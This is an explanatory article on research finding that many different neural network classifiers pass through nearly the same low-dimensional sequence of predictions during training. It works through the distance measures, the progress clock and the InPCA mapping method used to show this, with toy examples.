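# How different neural networks follow the same low-dimensional path of predictions during training

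## What it means for different networks to follow the same path

Image classifiers that differ in design, size and training method pass through nearly the same sequence of predictions as they learn. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained 2,296 neural networks on one set of photographs, saved about 70 copies of each during training, and compared the probabilities that the copies assigned to the possible labels for the same images. The roughly 150,000 copies lie close to a single low-dimensional surface in a space of 450,000 dimensions, and three dimensions account for most of the differences between copies. The surface runs from equal probabilities for every label towards the correct labels.

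Nothing in the way these networks are built obviously forces them to follow the same path. A large network can fit almost any labels, even random ones, and could in principle learn the right labels in any order, such as ships before frogs. Pratik Chaudhari, the paper's corresponding author, used the example of cats and dogs to explain why a shared path is surprising to Scheffler, who wrote about the work for the university. One person might tell the animals apart by their whiskers and another by their ears, and one would presume that different networks also use the pixels differently.

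### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image as a list of pixel values, transforms it through several layers of arithmetic, and outputs C numbers, one for each class the image might belong to. The architecture is the fixed part of the design, namely the number of layers, their widths, and what connects to what. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Residual networks (ResNets) add connections that skip layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them.

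The C raw outputs $z_1,\ldots,z_C$ can be any numbers. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1}+\cdots+e^{z_C}}$$

These are always positive and add up to 1. If the raw outputs are all equal, every class gets 1/C.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training images. A network that gives each of the C classes probability 1/C has a loss of log C, about 2.3 for ten classes. The loss falls to zero only if every correct label gets probability 1.

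Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. It usually computes the gradient from a small batch of images. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the batch gradient directly, while Adam rescales the step for each weight using the history of its gradients. The experimenter also chooses hyper-parameters, such as the step size and batch size, and may add regularization (for instance weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero) and data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the images. Together, these choices and the architecture make up a configuration. Mao and colleagues compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at particular moments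 in its training.

### Prediction space

Suppose there are only three images, showing a cat, a dog and a cat, and only two classes. A checkpoint gives each image a probability of being a cat, and the probability of dog is whatever is left over. Three numbers between 0 and 1 therefore describe everything the checkpoint predicts about these images, and one can draw it as a point in a cube. An invented training run might look like this:

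| | Image 1 (cat) | Image 2 (dog) | Image 3 (cat) | Probability of all three correct labels | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| Early checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.297 | 0.40 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.846 | 0.06 |
| Correct labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three columns of numbers are probabilities of "cat". The run starts at the centre of the cube and heads for one of its eight corners, each representing one way of labelling the three images. The curve it traces is its trajectory. This network became confident about the first image early and about the third one late. Another network might do the reverse, and its trajectory would then pass through a different part of the cube. Both networks are expected to finish near the same corner, because the loss is lowest there, so the finding of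 Mao and colleagues is about the paths networks take to reach it.

The same construction works for N images and C classes. Write $p_w^n(c)$ for the probability that a network with weights w gives to class c on image n, and let $\vec y = (y_1,\ldots,y_N)$ be any list of labels, right or wrong. The probability that the network gives to the whole list is the product

$$P_w(\vec y) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_w^n(y_n)$$

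The early checkpoint assigns the correct list (cat, dog, cat) a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.297, as in the table. We can multiply the probabilities because the network's predictions on different images are independent once the weights and images are fixed. Mao and colleagues point out that the images themselves need not be statistically independent, since the analysis holds them fixed. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct list's probability, divided by N.

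The product form also reduces the number of dimensions. There are $C^N$ possible lists of labels, so an arbitrary probability distribution over them takes $C^N-1$ numbers to describe, which is seven in the toy case. A product takes only $C-1$ numbers per image, or $N(C-1)$ in all. This is the number of dimensions of prediction space, the space whose points are the class probabilities that a network gives on a fixed list of inputs.

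The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Its training set has 50,000 images, so the prediction space for that set has 50,000 × 9 = 450,000 dimensions. The 10,000 test images, which the networks do not train on, have a separate prediction space of 90,000 dimensions. Each checkpoint therefore gives one point in each space.

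Two points serve as references. Ignorance, written $P_0$, gives every class probability 1/C on every input. In the toy case, it is the centre of the cube. Truth, written $P_*$, gives the correct label probability 1 on every input. A softmax never outputs exactly 1, so a trained network can get very close to truth but cannot reach it.

Networks usually begin near ignorance because the usual random weights tend to give raw outputs that are close together. However, Mao and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 started 0.91 times as far from ignorance as truth is. The cause was batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals using running estimates of their mean and spread. Those estimates start at default values unrelated to the data, so the signals in the last layers become very large. Passing a few batches of images through the network before training puts it back near ignorance.

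### Why compare outputs and not weights

Training changes a network's weights, but comparing the weights directly is difficult, partly because different architectures have different lists of them. The smallest network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a small ResNet, has about 0.3 million weights and the largest has 43.9 million, and there is no meaningful way to subtract one list from the other. Their predictions can be compared because both networks give ten probabilities for each of the same 50,000 images.

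Even within one architecture, the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how different the networks are, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry, in the strictest sense, as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output unchanged on every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two common ones for a hidden layer that computes $\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$, where j runs over the units and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping two units, with all their weights and biases, only reorders the terms of the sum. If σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones as they are, then multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number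 and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the output either. Since that number can be arbitrarily large, two networks that compute the same function can have weights that are arbitrarily far apart.

The swaps alone give a fully connected network with hidden layers of widths $n_1,\ldots,n_L$ at least $n_1! \times \cdots \times n_L!$ relabellings, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). For the fully connected network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which has hidden layers of 1024, 512, 256 and 128 units, this product has more than 4,500 digits.

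Mao and colleagues also checked whether the weights share a low-dimensional structure. They looked for a few directions in weight space that would account for all runs of the same configuration that differed only in initialization, and found none. The share of the variance that the top few directions explained fell in proportion to the number of initializations, as one would expect if each new run added its own directions.

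### Few dimensions in weight space are a separate matter

This is in slight tension with older work in which training does look low-dimensional in the weights. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. After a short period of training, the gradient lay almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes, and this subspace then changed only slowly. They suggested that learning may happen mostly inside it.

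That suggestion has not held up well. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) kept only the part of each step that lies in the top subspace, and the training loss stopped falling. When they kept only the small remainder instead, training was as effective as before. They attribute the gradient's alignment with the top subspace mainly to noise from small batches, because a little noise in the steep directions produces a large gradient but little net movement.

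Newer evidence concerns the path of the weights rather than the gradient. It comes largely from studies of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the path of a run's attention weights. In related experiments, Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, rebuilt final models using only two to six directions of their weight paths and recovered more than 95% of their original accuracy.

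These results each concern a single run. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) compared runs of transformers built only from attention layers. The weight paths collapsed onto three or four dimensions whatever the random seed, but the orientation of those dimensions differed between seeds. This agrees with the check by Mao and colleagues in that each run can keep to a few directions while the runs together need many. The collapse may not be general, since it disappeared when Xu added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain.

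One substantial claim that models share structure in their weights comes from *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). (This Chaudhari is Shravan Chaudhari of Johns Hopkins.) The paper analyses more than 1,200 models and reports that models of one architecture, trained on different tasks, share a small set of directions in each layer. Many of the models were adapted from a common pretrained network, which would help to produce such a result, but the analysis also includes nine ResNet-50s trained independently from scratch. When rebuilt from shared directions, these averaged 77.9% accuracy on tasks not used to find those directions, compared with 81.0% for the originals. It is not clear that this contradicts Mao and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues decompose finished models layer by layer and look for directions common to slices of the weight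 matrices, which is a weaker requirement than whole weight vectors from many runs lying in one small subspace. They also study one architecture at a time, and note that no current method compares such subspaces across architectures.

A low-dimensional path in weight space doesn't imply a low-dimensional path in prediction space, or the reverse. Imagine a network with a single weight w that gives image n, summarized by a number $x_n$, the probability $(1+\sin(w x_n))/2$ of being a cat. The weight can only move along a line, but for typical values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the predictions eventually pass arbitrarily close to every point in the cube. Real networks are less extreme, but as Mao and colleagues explain, the matrix that converts a small change of weights into a change of predictions also changes as the weights move, so a flat path in one space can bend through many dimensions of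 the other. Conversely, the weights of a trained network and all its relabelled copies spread out in a vast number of directions, but the copies all make the same predictions, so they are a single point in prediction space.

### What can be predicted, what can be expressed, what training visits

Mao and colleagues' finding of low dimension applies only to the predictions that networks make during training, not to all the predictions they are able to make. Prediction space contains every possible assignment of probabilities to the images, so for CIFAR-10 it has 450,000 dimensions. A given architecture can express only a subset of these predictions, the points $P_w$ for all possible weights w. The points that training runs actually visit form a still smaller set, which Mao and colleagues call the training manifold. A manifold is a smooth surface of any number of dimensions.

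The finding is nontrivial because the set of predictions a deep network can express is not itself a thin surface. The number of weights limits the dimension of this set, but for the small ResNet the limit is about 300,000, which is below the 450,000 dimensions of the full space but far more than a handful. By contrast, a model with one weight that gives image n the cat probability $1/(1+e^{-w x_n})$ can only produce points on one curve through the cube, so every training run would have to follow that curve.

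Random labels give more direct evidence that training can reach other parts of prediction space. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned classes. The predictions moved towards corners of prediction space far from truth, where the same architecture does not go when trained on the real labels. The regions that training visits therefore depend on the labels and the starting point, as well as on the network.

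"Low-dimensional" also needs the authors' qualifier "effectively", because the checkpoints do not lie exactly on a surface with three dimensions, or even fifty. Their spread is large in a few directions and shrinks quickly in the rest, a pattern physicists call sloppy. Trajectories of different architectures remain distinguishable within this spread. The number of directions needed to capture it depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of predictions.

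## Measuring the distance between two networks' predictions

Checking whether two training runs follow the same path requires a way to measure the distance between checkpoints and a rule for matching the checkpoints of one run to those of the other. Some standard distances would make almost any collection of runs look high-dimensional, and matching checkpoints by training time would make two runs that follow the same path at different speeds look different.

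### Why the Hellinger distance fails with many images

For a single image n, the overlap between the predictions of checkpoints u and v is

$$b_n = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

It equals 1 if the two predictions are identical and 0 if no class has positive probability in both. Over all N images, the overlap between the joint distributions $P_u$ and $P_v$ is the product $B = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_N$, because the joint probabilities are themselves products. The squared Hellinger distance, a common measure of how different two distributions are, depends only on this product:

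$$d_H^2(P_u,P_v) = \sum_{\vec y}\left(\sqrt{P_u(\vec y)}-\sqrt{P_v(\vec y)}\right)^2 = 2(1-B)$$

It runs from 0 to 2. Suppose that one pair of checkpoints has an overlap of 0.99 on every image, and a second, less similar pair has 0.95:

| Number of images | Squared Hellinger, overlap 0.99 | Squared Hellinger, overlap 0.95 | Bhattacharyya, overlap 0.99 | Bhattacharyya, overlap 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
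| 1 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.803 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 1.268 | 1.988 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1.9999 | 2.0000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 50,000 | 2.0000 | 2.0000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |

With one image, the second pair is five times as far apart as the first. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the joint overlaps are about $10^{-218}$ and $10^{-1114}$, so both pairs are effectively at the maximum Hellinger distance. The last two columns show the remedy, which is explained below.

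The square roots of the joint probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the overlap B is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. If the overlap is near zero for every pair of checkpoints, the vectors are all nearly at right angles, so the checkpoints are almost equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, point out that M equidistant points need M − 1 ordinary dimensions. For 150,000 checkpoints, that would be 149,999 dimensions, which would hide any shared low-dimensional path.

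Multiplying over images makes the Hellinger distance saturate, but the distance is still usable for one prediction at a time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which changes a network's internal activations to steer its output, averages the squared Hellinger distance over 16 prompts, and such an average does not saturate.

### The limit of zero replicas

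Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, approached the problem from physics, using the Ising model as one of their examples. The model is a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. For a given magnetic field and coupling between neighbours, it assigns a probability to every configuration of the grid. A 2 × 2 grid has 16 configurations and a 4 × 4 grid has 65,536. They sampled many values of the field and coupling, and placed each distribution on a sphere by using the square roots of its probabilities as coordinates. The distributions for the larger grid wrapped further around the sphere and were more nearly the same distance from one another. Four independent copies of the small grid, treated as one system, showed the same effect.

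Copies, or replicas, are therefore a way of adjusting how large a system is. If b is the overlap between two distributions, r replicas have overlap $b^r$. Quinn and colleagues double the square roots, which makes squared distances four times larger than above, so the squared Hellinger distance per replica is

$$d_r^2 = \frac{8\,(1-b^r)}{r}$$

With many replicas, this approaches 8/r for every pair of different distributions, and all contrast is lost. Quinn and colleagues went in the other direction and let r shrink to zero. Since $b^r = e^{r\log b} \approx 1 + r\log b$ for small r,

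$$\lim_{r\to 0} \frac{8\,(1-b^r)}{r} = -8\log b$$

For b = 0.95, the formula gives 0.080 with a hundred replicas, 0.400 with one, 0.409 with a tenth of one, and 0.410 as the number of replicas approaches zero. A tenth of a replica has no physical meaning, but the formula can still be evaluated there, and the same trick is standard in the theory of disordered magnets.

Apart from the factor of 8, this is the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log b$, which the statistician Anil Kumar Bhattacharyya introduced in the 1940s. Physicists would call the result intensive: like temperature, and unlike energy, it does not grow with the size of the system. For two checkpoints, the Bhattacharyya distance per image is

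$$d_B(P_u,P_v) = -\frac{1}{N}\log B = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log b_n$$

Quinn and colleagues only hypothesized that a solution to the problem of too many replicas would also work for systems that are large to begin with. It works for a classifier because the images enter the joint distribution as independent factors, much like replicas that differ from one another. The logarithm turns their product into a sum, and dividing by N gives an average.

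### Distance to truth, and distances between checkpoints

Truth gives the correct label $y_n^*$ probability 1 and every other label 0, so only one term of the overlap survives and $b_n = \sqrt{p_w^n(y_n^*)}$. Hence

$$d_B(P_w,P_*) = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_w^n(y_n^*)$$

The distance from a network's predictions to the truth is half the cross-entropy loss when the labels are hard, meaning that every probability is exactly 0 or 1. Ignorance, which assigns equal probability to all C classes, is ½ log C from truth. That is 1.15 for ten classes and 3.45 for a thousand, which gives a useful scale for judging other distances. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Mao and colleagues trained their networks on smoothed labels, which give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over the others, so the loss on these labels is not twice the distance to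 truth.

A checkpoint's distance to truth therefore gives no information beyond its loss, but the distances between checkpoints do. The early checkpoint in the invented cat-and-dog run gave the correct labels of its three images probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. A second network with probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 would have the same loss and would also be 0.20 from truth. But the two networks would be 0.059 apart, because they learned different images first.

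Under the Bhattacharyya distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. In the invented run, the early checkpoint is 0.074 from the late one, which is 0.028 from truth. These add up to 0.102, about half the direct distance of 0.202 from the early checkpoint to truth. The detour is still shorter after taking the square root of each distance (0.439 against 0.450), so the distance's resemblance to a squared length doesn't fully explain this. Quinn and colleagues give a more extreme example with coins. A coin that always lands heads is infinitely far from one that always lands tails, yet both are a finite distance from a fair coin.

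They suggest that breaking this rule, the triangle inequality, lets distances keep their contrast in high dimensions. But no arrangement of points in ordinary space can then reproduce the distances, so some axes of an embedding built from them have to count negatively toward distance. Two checkpoints are also infinitely far apart if they are completely certain of different labels for one image, even if they agree on the other 49,999. Rounding can cause this because a computer may store a tiny probability as zero, so computing with the logarithms of the probabilities is safer.

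### What other distances change

The main alternative is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The ordinary KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over labels drawn from p. For one image on which two checkpoints predict p and q, the divergences in both directions add up to

$$\sum_{c}\bigl(p(c)-q(c)\bigr)\bigl(\log p(c)-\log q(c)\bigr)$$

The distance between the checkpoints is the average of this sum over all images. It does not saturate either, but it puts truth infinitely far from every network, because truth gives the wrong labels probability zero. A third option treats each prediction as a point on a sphere and averages the angles between them:

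$$d_G(P_u,P_v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\arccos b_n$$

The angles are in radians, so this distance never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. One image with two classes is enough to show how the three differ. The table gives the distance from uniform guessing as the probability of the correct label rises:

| Probability of the correct label | Bhattacharyya | Symmetrized KL | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
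| 0.9 | 0.112 | 0.879 | 0.464 |
| 0.99 | 0.256 | 2.252 | 0.685 |
| 0.999 | 0.316 | 3.446 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 0.347 | infinite | 0.785 |

A change in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is small when measured as an angle but large in symmetrized KL. Mao and colleagues note that symmetrized KL stretches out the last part of training, so it would suit a study of how networks differ once they fit the data. They also considered using a single angle for the joint distribution, the arccosine of B, but rejected it because it saturates as the Hellinger distance does, making checkpoints seem to jump abruptly from ignorance to truth.

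### The Fisher information metric

For nearby predictions, these distances all agree up to a choice of units. What they share is the Fisher information metric, which measures how easily one could tell two nearly identical predictions apart from the labels they generate. If a prediction changes by a small amount dp(c) for each class, the squared length of the change is

$$ds^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{dp(c)^2}{p(c)}$$

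If we draw labels at random from a two-class prediction and the probability of "cat" moves from 0.50 to 0.51, it takes about 2,500 draws for the difference to equal one standard deviation of the chance variation. A move from 0.05 to 0.06 takes only about 500, because there is less chance variation when "cat" is rare. The number of draws is roughly $1/ds^2$, where $ds$ is the length of the move, so the second move is a little over twice as long as the first.

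For a small change in one prediction, symmetrized KL equals $ds^2$, the Bhattacharyya distance equals $ds^2/8$, and the angle equals $ds/2$. These relations nearly hold for much larger changes too. In the table, at a probability of 0.9, symmetrized KL divided by eight is 0.110 and the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.112. Large differences appear only when predictions approach certainty.

The Bhattacharyya distance is one reasonable choice among several. In *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*, Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2020) applied the zero-replica limit to a broad class of divergences and obtained combinations of Rényi divergences. This family includes the Bhattacharyya and KL distances, and all its members follow the Fisher metric at short range.

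Plain Euclidean distance between probabilities treats the moves from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.05 to 0.06 as equally long. It is appropriate, however, when a model predicts a number with fixed Gaussian noise. Quinn, Clement and colleagues showed that the zero-replica distance then reduces to the squared Euclidean distance divided by the variance of the noise. This is why Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) could use ordinary Euclidean geometry in their theory of linear regression in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*. The distances in that theory are not in the same units as those in the classification experiments.

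### A clock for comparing runs

Comparing two training runs epoch by epoch, where an epoch is one pass through the training images, can make them look different when they differ only in speed. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) explain this problem in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*. Suppose an imaginary copy of a run moves along exactly the same curve at twice the speed. At the tenth epoch, the copy is where the original will be at the twentieth, so the distance between them is positive. Adding up these distances would suggest that the runs follow different paths. Real networks learn at very different speeds, particularly early on.

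A better measure of training progress depends only on a checkpoint's position in prediction space. Ramesh et al. and Mao et al. measure progress along the geodesic from ignorance to truth, which is the same for every network given the same images and labels.

To find the geodesic, one replaces each prediction by the square roots of its probabilities, $(\sqrt{p(1)},\ldots,\sqrt{p(C)})$. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so the prediction becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. With two classes, it is a point on a quarter circle, and uniform guessing is halfway along, at 45 degrees. If $p = y^2$, the term $dp^2/p$ in the Fisher metric becomes $4\,dy^2$, so Fisher length is twice the ordinary length along the sphere.

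The shortest route between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. If $\theta_n = \arccos b_n$ is the angle between the two predictions on image n, then a fraction α of the way from $P_u$ to $P_v$ the prediction is

$$\sqrt{p^{n,\alpha}_{u,v}(c)} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta_n)}{\sin\theta_n}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta_n)}{\sin\theta_n}\sqrt{p_v^n(c)}$$

The prediction for each image moves along its own arc, and all images share the same α. On the path from ignorance to truth with ten classes, the correct label therefore has the same probability for every image, which is 0.19 a tenth of the way along, 0.66 halfway and 0.98 at nine tenths. The correct label is the most probable one for every image as soon as α exceeds zero.

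The geodesic from ignorance to truth serves as a ruler, and need not be a path that any network could follow during training. Teoh and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves centred on different values. A model that can only produce bell curves of one fixed width has to slide the first across to the second. The shortest route through all possible distributions instead shrinks the first bell curve in place while the second grows, passing through two-humped shapes that the model cannot produce.

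### Progress

The progress of a checkpoint is the position of the closest point on this ruler:

$$s_w = \underset{\alpha\in[0,1]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d_G\left(P_w, P_{0,*}^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $P_{0,*}^{\alpha}$ is the point a fraction α of the way from ignorance to truth, and $d_G$ is the average angle defined earlier. Finding progress requires a one-dimensional search, which Mao and colleagues do by bisection.

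In the cat-and-dog run, there are two classes, so the prediction for each image lies on a quarter circle, with ignorance 45 degrees from truth. The early checkpoint's correct-label probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55 correspond to points 18, 39.2 and 42 degrees from truth. The position that minimizes the average angle to three points on an arc is the middle point, so progress is 1 − 39.2/45, or 0.13. At the late checkpoint, the middle image is 12.9 degrees from truth and progress is 0.71. By the early checkpoint, the loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, mostly because the network has learned the first image, but progress is still low because the predictions for the other two images have barely moved.

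Because progress resembles a median, a network can make many errors without lowering it. Mao and colleagues show in an appendix that if a network is completely certain of its answer on every image, whether right or wrong, its progress is exactly 1 whenever its error rate is below $1-1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 68% for ten classes. Such a network could mislabel six images in ten and have the same progress as a perfect one.

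This happens because wrong answers affect progress less than right ones. As the point on the geodesic moves from ignorance to truth, its angle to a confident correct prediction falls from 1.25 radians to zero. Its angle to a confident wrong prediction also starts at 1.25 but rises only to 1.57, a right angle, which is the largest possible angle between two predictions. Close to truth, a small step forward reduces the angle for each correct image three times as much as it increases the angle for each wrong one. Progress therefore stays at 1 until three quarters of the answers are wrong. The published bound is valid but not tight, and the exact threshold is $\sqrt{C-1}/(1+\sqrt{C-1})$.

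The failure comes from averaging the angles. Minimizing the average of their squares instead would give a progress of about 0.65 for a fully confident ten-class network with half its answers wrong. Keeping the published definition does little harm as long as one also looks at the loss, which is infinite for a network that is certain of a wrong answer. Mao and colleagues say that high progress with high error occurs when there are few images and many classes. They rarely saw it on the training images, but some networks had very high progress on the test images despite their errors. Conversely, some of their convolutional networks trained with Adam labelled every training image correctly but had progress below 1. This can happen because the correct label only has to be the most probable one, not certain. Progress and error were still closely related over the whole experiment, and they think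 that using training error instead of progress to track training would have led to similar conclusions.

### The distance between two runs

Two runs will hardly ever have saved checkpoints at exactly the same progress, so the remaining step is to fill the gaps. Suppose consecutive checkpoints of a run have progress 0.40 and 0.50, and one wants its predictions at 0.43. The target is 30% of the way between them, so one sets α = 0.3 in the geodesic formula, with the two checkpoints as the endpoints. In general,

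$$\alpha = \frac{s-s_k}{s_{k+1}-s_k}$$

for a target s between the progress values $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$. This is an approximation, because progress need not rise evenly along the connecting arc, and it works best if the checkpoints are close together. Mao and colleagues saved theirs more often near the beginning of training, when predictions change fastest. The recipe also presumes that progress rises from one checkpoint to the next. If a run slips back, it passes the same progress more than once, and whoever does the analysis has to choose which passage to use.

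The distance between two trajectories $\tau_u$ and $\tau_v$ is then the average Bhattacharyya distance between them at equal progress:

$$d_{traj}(\tau_u,\tau_v) = \int_0^1 d_B\left(P_{u(s)},P_{v(s)}\right)ds$$

Here $P_{u(s)}$ is the filled-in prediction of run u at progress s. In practice, Ramesh and colleagues replace the integral with an average over a uniform grid of progress values. The result has the same units as the distance between two checkpoints, so for ten classes one can compare it with the distance of 1.15 between ignorance and truth.

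Adding up the Fisher lengths of a trajectory's small steps gives its total length. Ramesh and colleagues propose comparing this with the length of the geodesic to measure how inefficiently a network trains. Their formula takes $ds^2$ to be four times the Bhattacharyya distance, but the correct factor is eight, so their lengths are too short by a factor of √2. The ratio of two lengths is unaffected if both come from the same formula.

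The trajectory distance ignores training speed by design, so two networks that trace the same curve are at distance zero even if one needs ten times as many epochs. It also requires both runs to cover all or nearly all of the range of progress. Mao and colleagues computed it only for networks that reached zero training error, which excludes runs that stalled.

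## Drawing thousands of checkpoints in a few dimensions

Mao and colleagues compared 151,407 checkpoints, so the table of distances between them has about 23 billion entries, too many to read directly. Intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which Quinn, Clement and colleagues introduced together with the zero-replica limit, turns such a table into a map where each checkpoint is a point and the axes are ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for.

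### From distances to coordinates

Given the predictions of m checkpoints on the same images, the procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the m × m matrix D, whose entry $D_{uv}$ is the Bhattacharyya distance per image between checkpoints u and v.
2. Center the matrix: $W = -\tfrac12 LDL$, where L has entries $1-1/m$ on the diagonal and $-1/m$ elsewhere. If $r_u$ is the average of row u of D and g is the average of all its entries, this means
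$$W_{uv} = -\tfrac12\left(D_{uv} - r_u - r_v + g\right)$$
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of W and the matching eigenvectors $U_k$, scaled to length 1. Sort them by the size of the eigenvalue, ignoring its sign.
4. Give checkpoint u the coordinate $X_{uk} = \sqrt{|\lambda_k|}\,U_{uk}$ on axis k, and note whether $\lambda_k$ is positive or negative.

If the entries of D were squared distances between points in ordinary space, centering would make $W_{uv}$ the dot product of the positions of u and v, measured from the average of all the points. The remaining steps would then be ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. Statisticians have used this method of turning distances into coordinates, called classical multidimensional scaling, since the 1950s. InPCA applies it to a distance suited to probabilities. Because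 InPCA has no settings to tune and no random seed, the same checkpoints always give the same map, up to mirror images of the axes.

Quinn and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Each point represented one of 10,000 test images, and the points formed ten clusters as training went on. Mao and colleagues instead use each point to represent a whole checkpoint, described by its predictions on all the images.

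### Three predictions worked by hand

Take one image, two classes and three checkpoints that predict A = (0.99, 0.01), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0.01, 0.99). A and C are each 0.256 from B and 1.614 from each other. The row averages of D are 0.623, 0.171 and 0.623, and the overall average is 0.472. Centering gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.387 & 0.033 & -0.420\\ 0.033 & -0.066 & 0.033\\ -0.420 & 0.033 & 0.387 \end{pmatrix}$$

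Every row adds up to zero, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. This always happens, and m checkpoints therefore never need more than m − 1 axes. The other eigenvectors point along (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 0.807, and along (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue −0.099. The coordinates are:

| Prediction | Axis 1 (eigenvalue 0.807) | Axis 2 (eigenvalue −0.099) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0.99, 0.01) | 0.635 | 0.128 |
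| B = (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.256 |
| C = (0.01, 0.99) | −0.635 | 0.128 |

The distance between two points is the squared difference on axis 1 minus the squared difference on axis 2. For A and B, this gives 0.635² − 0.384² = 0.256, the correct value. A and C have the same position on axis 2, so their distance is 1.27², or about 1.61.

Axis 1 separates the predictions by the class they favour, and axis 2 by how certain they are. Quinn and colleagues found the same two leading axes when they mapped 2,000 biased coins, and differences along the second axis again subtracted from the squared distance.

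### Axes that count negatively

In ordinary space, the diagonal entries of W would be squared distances from the centre, which can't be negative. The entry for B is −0.066, so no ordinary arrangement of points fits this table. If the distances are squared lengths, the sides of the triangle would be 0.506, 0.506 and 1.271, but the two short sides add up to less than the long one. The eigenvalue of axis 2 is $(4D_{AB}-D_{AC})/6$, which is negative exactly when this happens. With four or more checkpoints, negative eigenvalues can appear even if the lengths between every three checkpoints form a valid triangle.

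The symmetrized KL divergence gives another way to see where negative axes come from. For two coins with probabilities p and q of heads, it is the difference in probability, x = p − q, times the difference in log-odds, y = log(p/(1−p)) − log(q/(1−q)). Any product is a difference of two squares:

$$xy = \left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{x-y}{2}\right)^2$$

Teoh and colleagues used this identity to build a map called isKL, which gives each parameter of a suitable model one positive axis and one negative axis. Coins have only one parameter, so they fit exactly into two axes. Under the Bhattacharyya distance, the same coins seem to need infinitely many axes, each much less important than the one before. The number of axes in an InPCA map therefore isn't the number of independent ways the predictions can vary.

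Physicists call a space with both kinds of axis Minkowski space, after the geometry of special relativity, where time counts negatively. They call the negative axes time-like. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that these axes make a map less intuitive to read. A separation along a negative axis should reduce the distance between two points, but on paper it increases it. In the example, the true squared distance between A and B is 0.256, but on paper it is 0.551. Two points can even appear well apart when the distance between them is zero.

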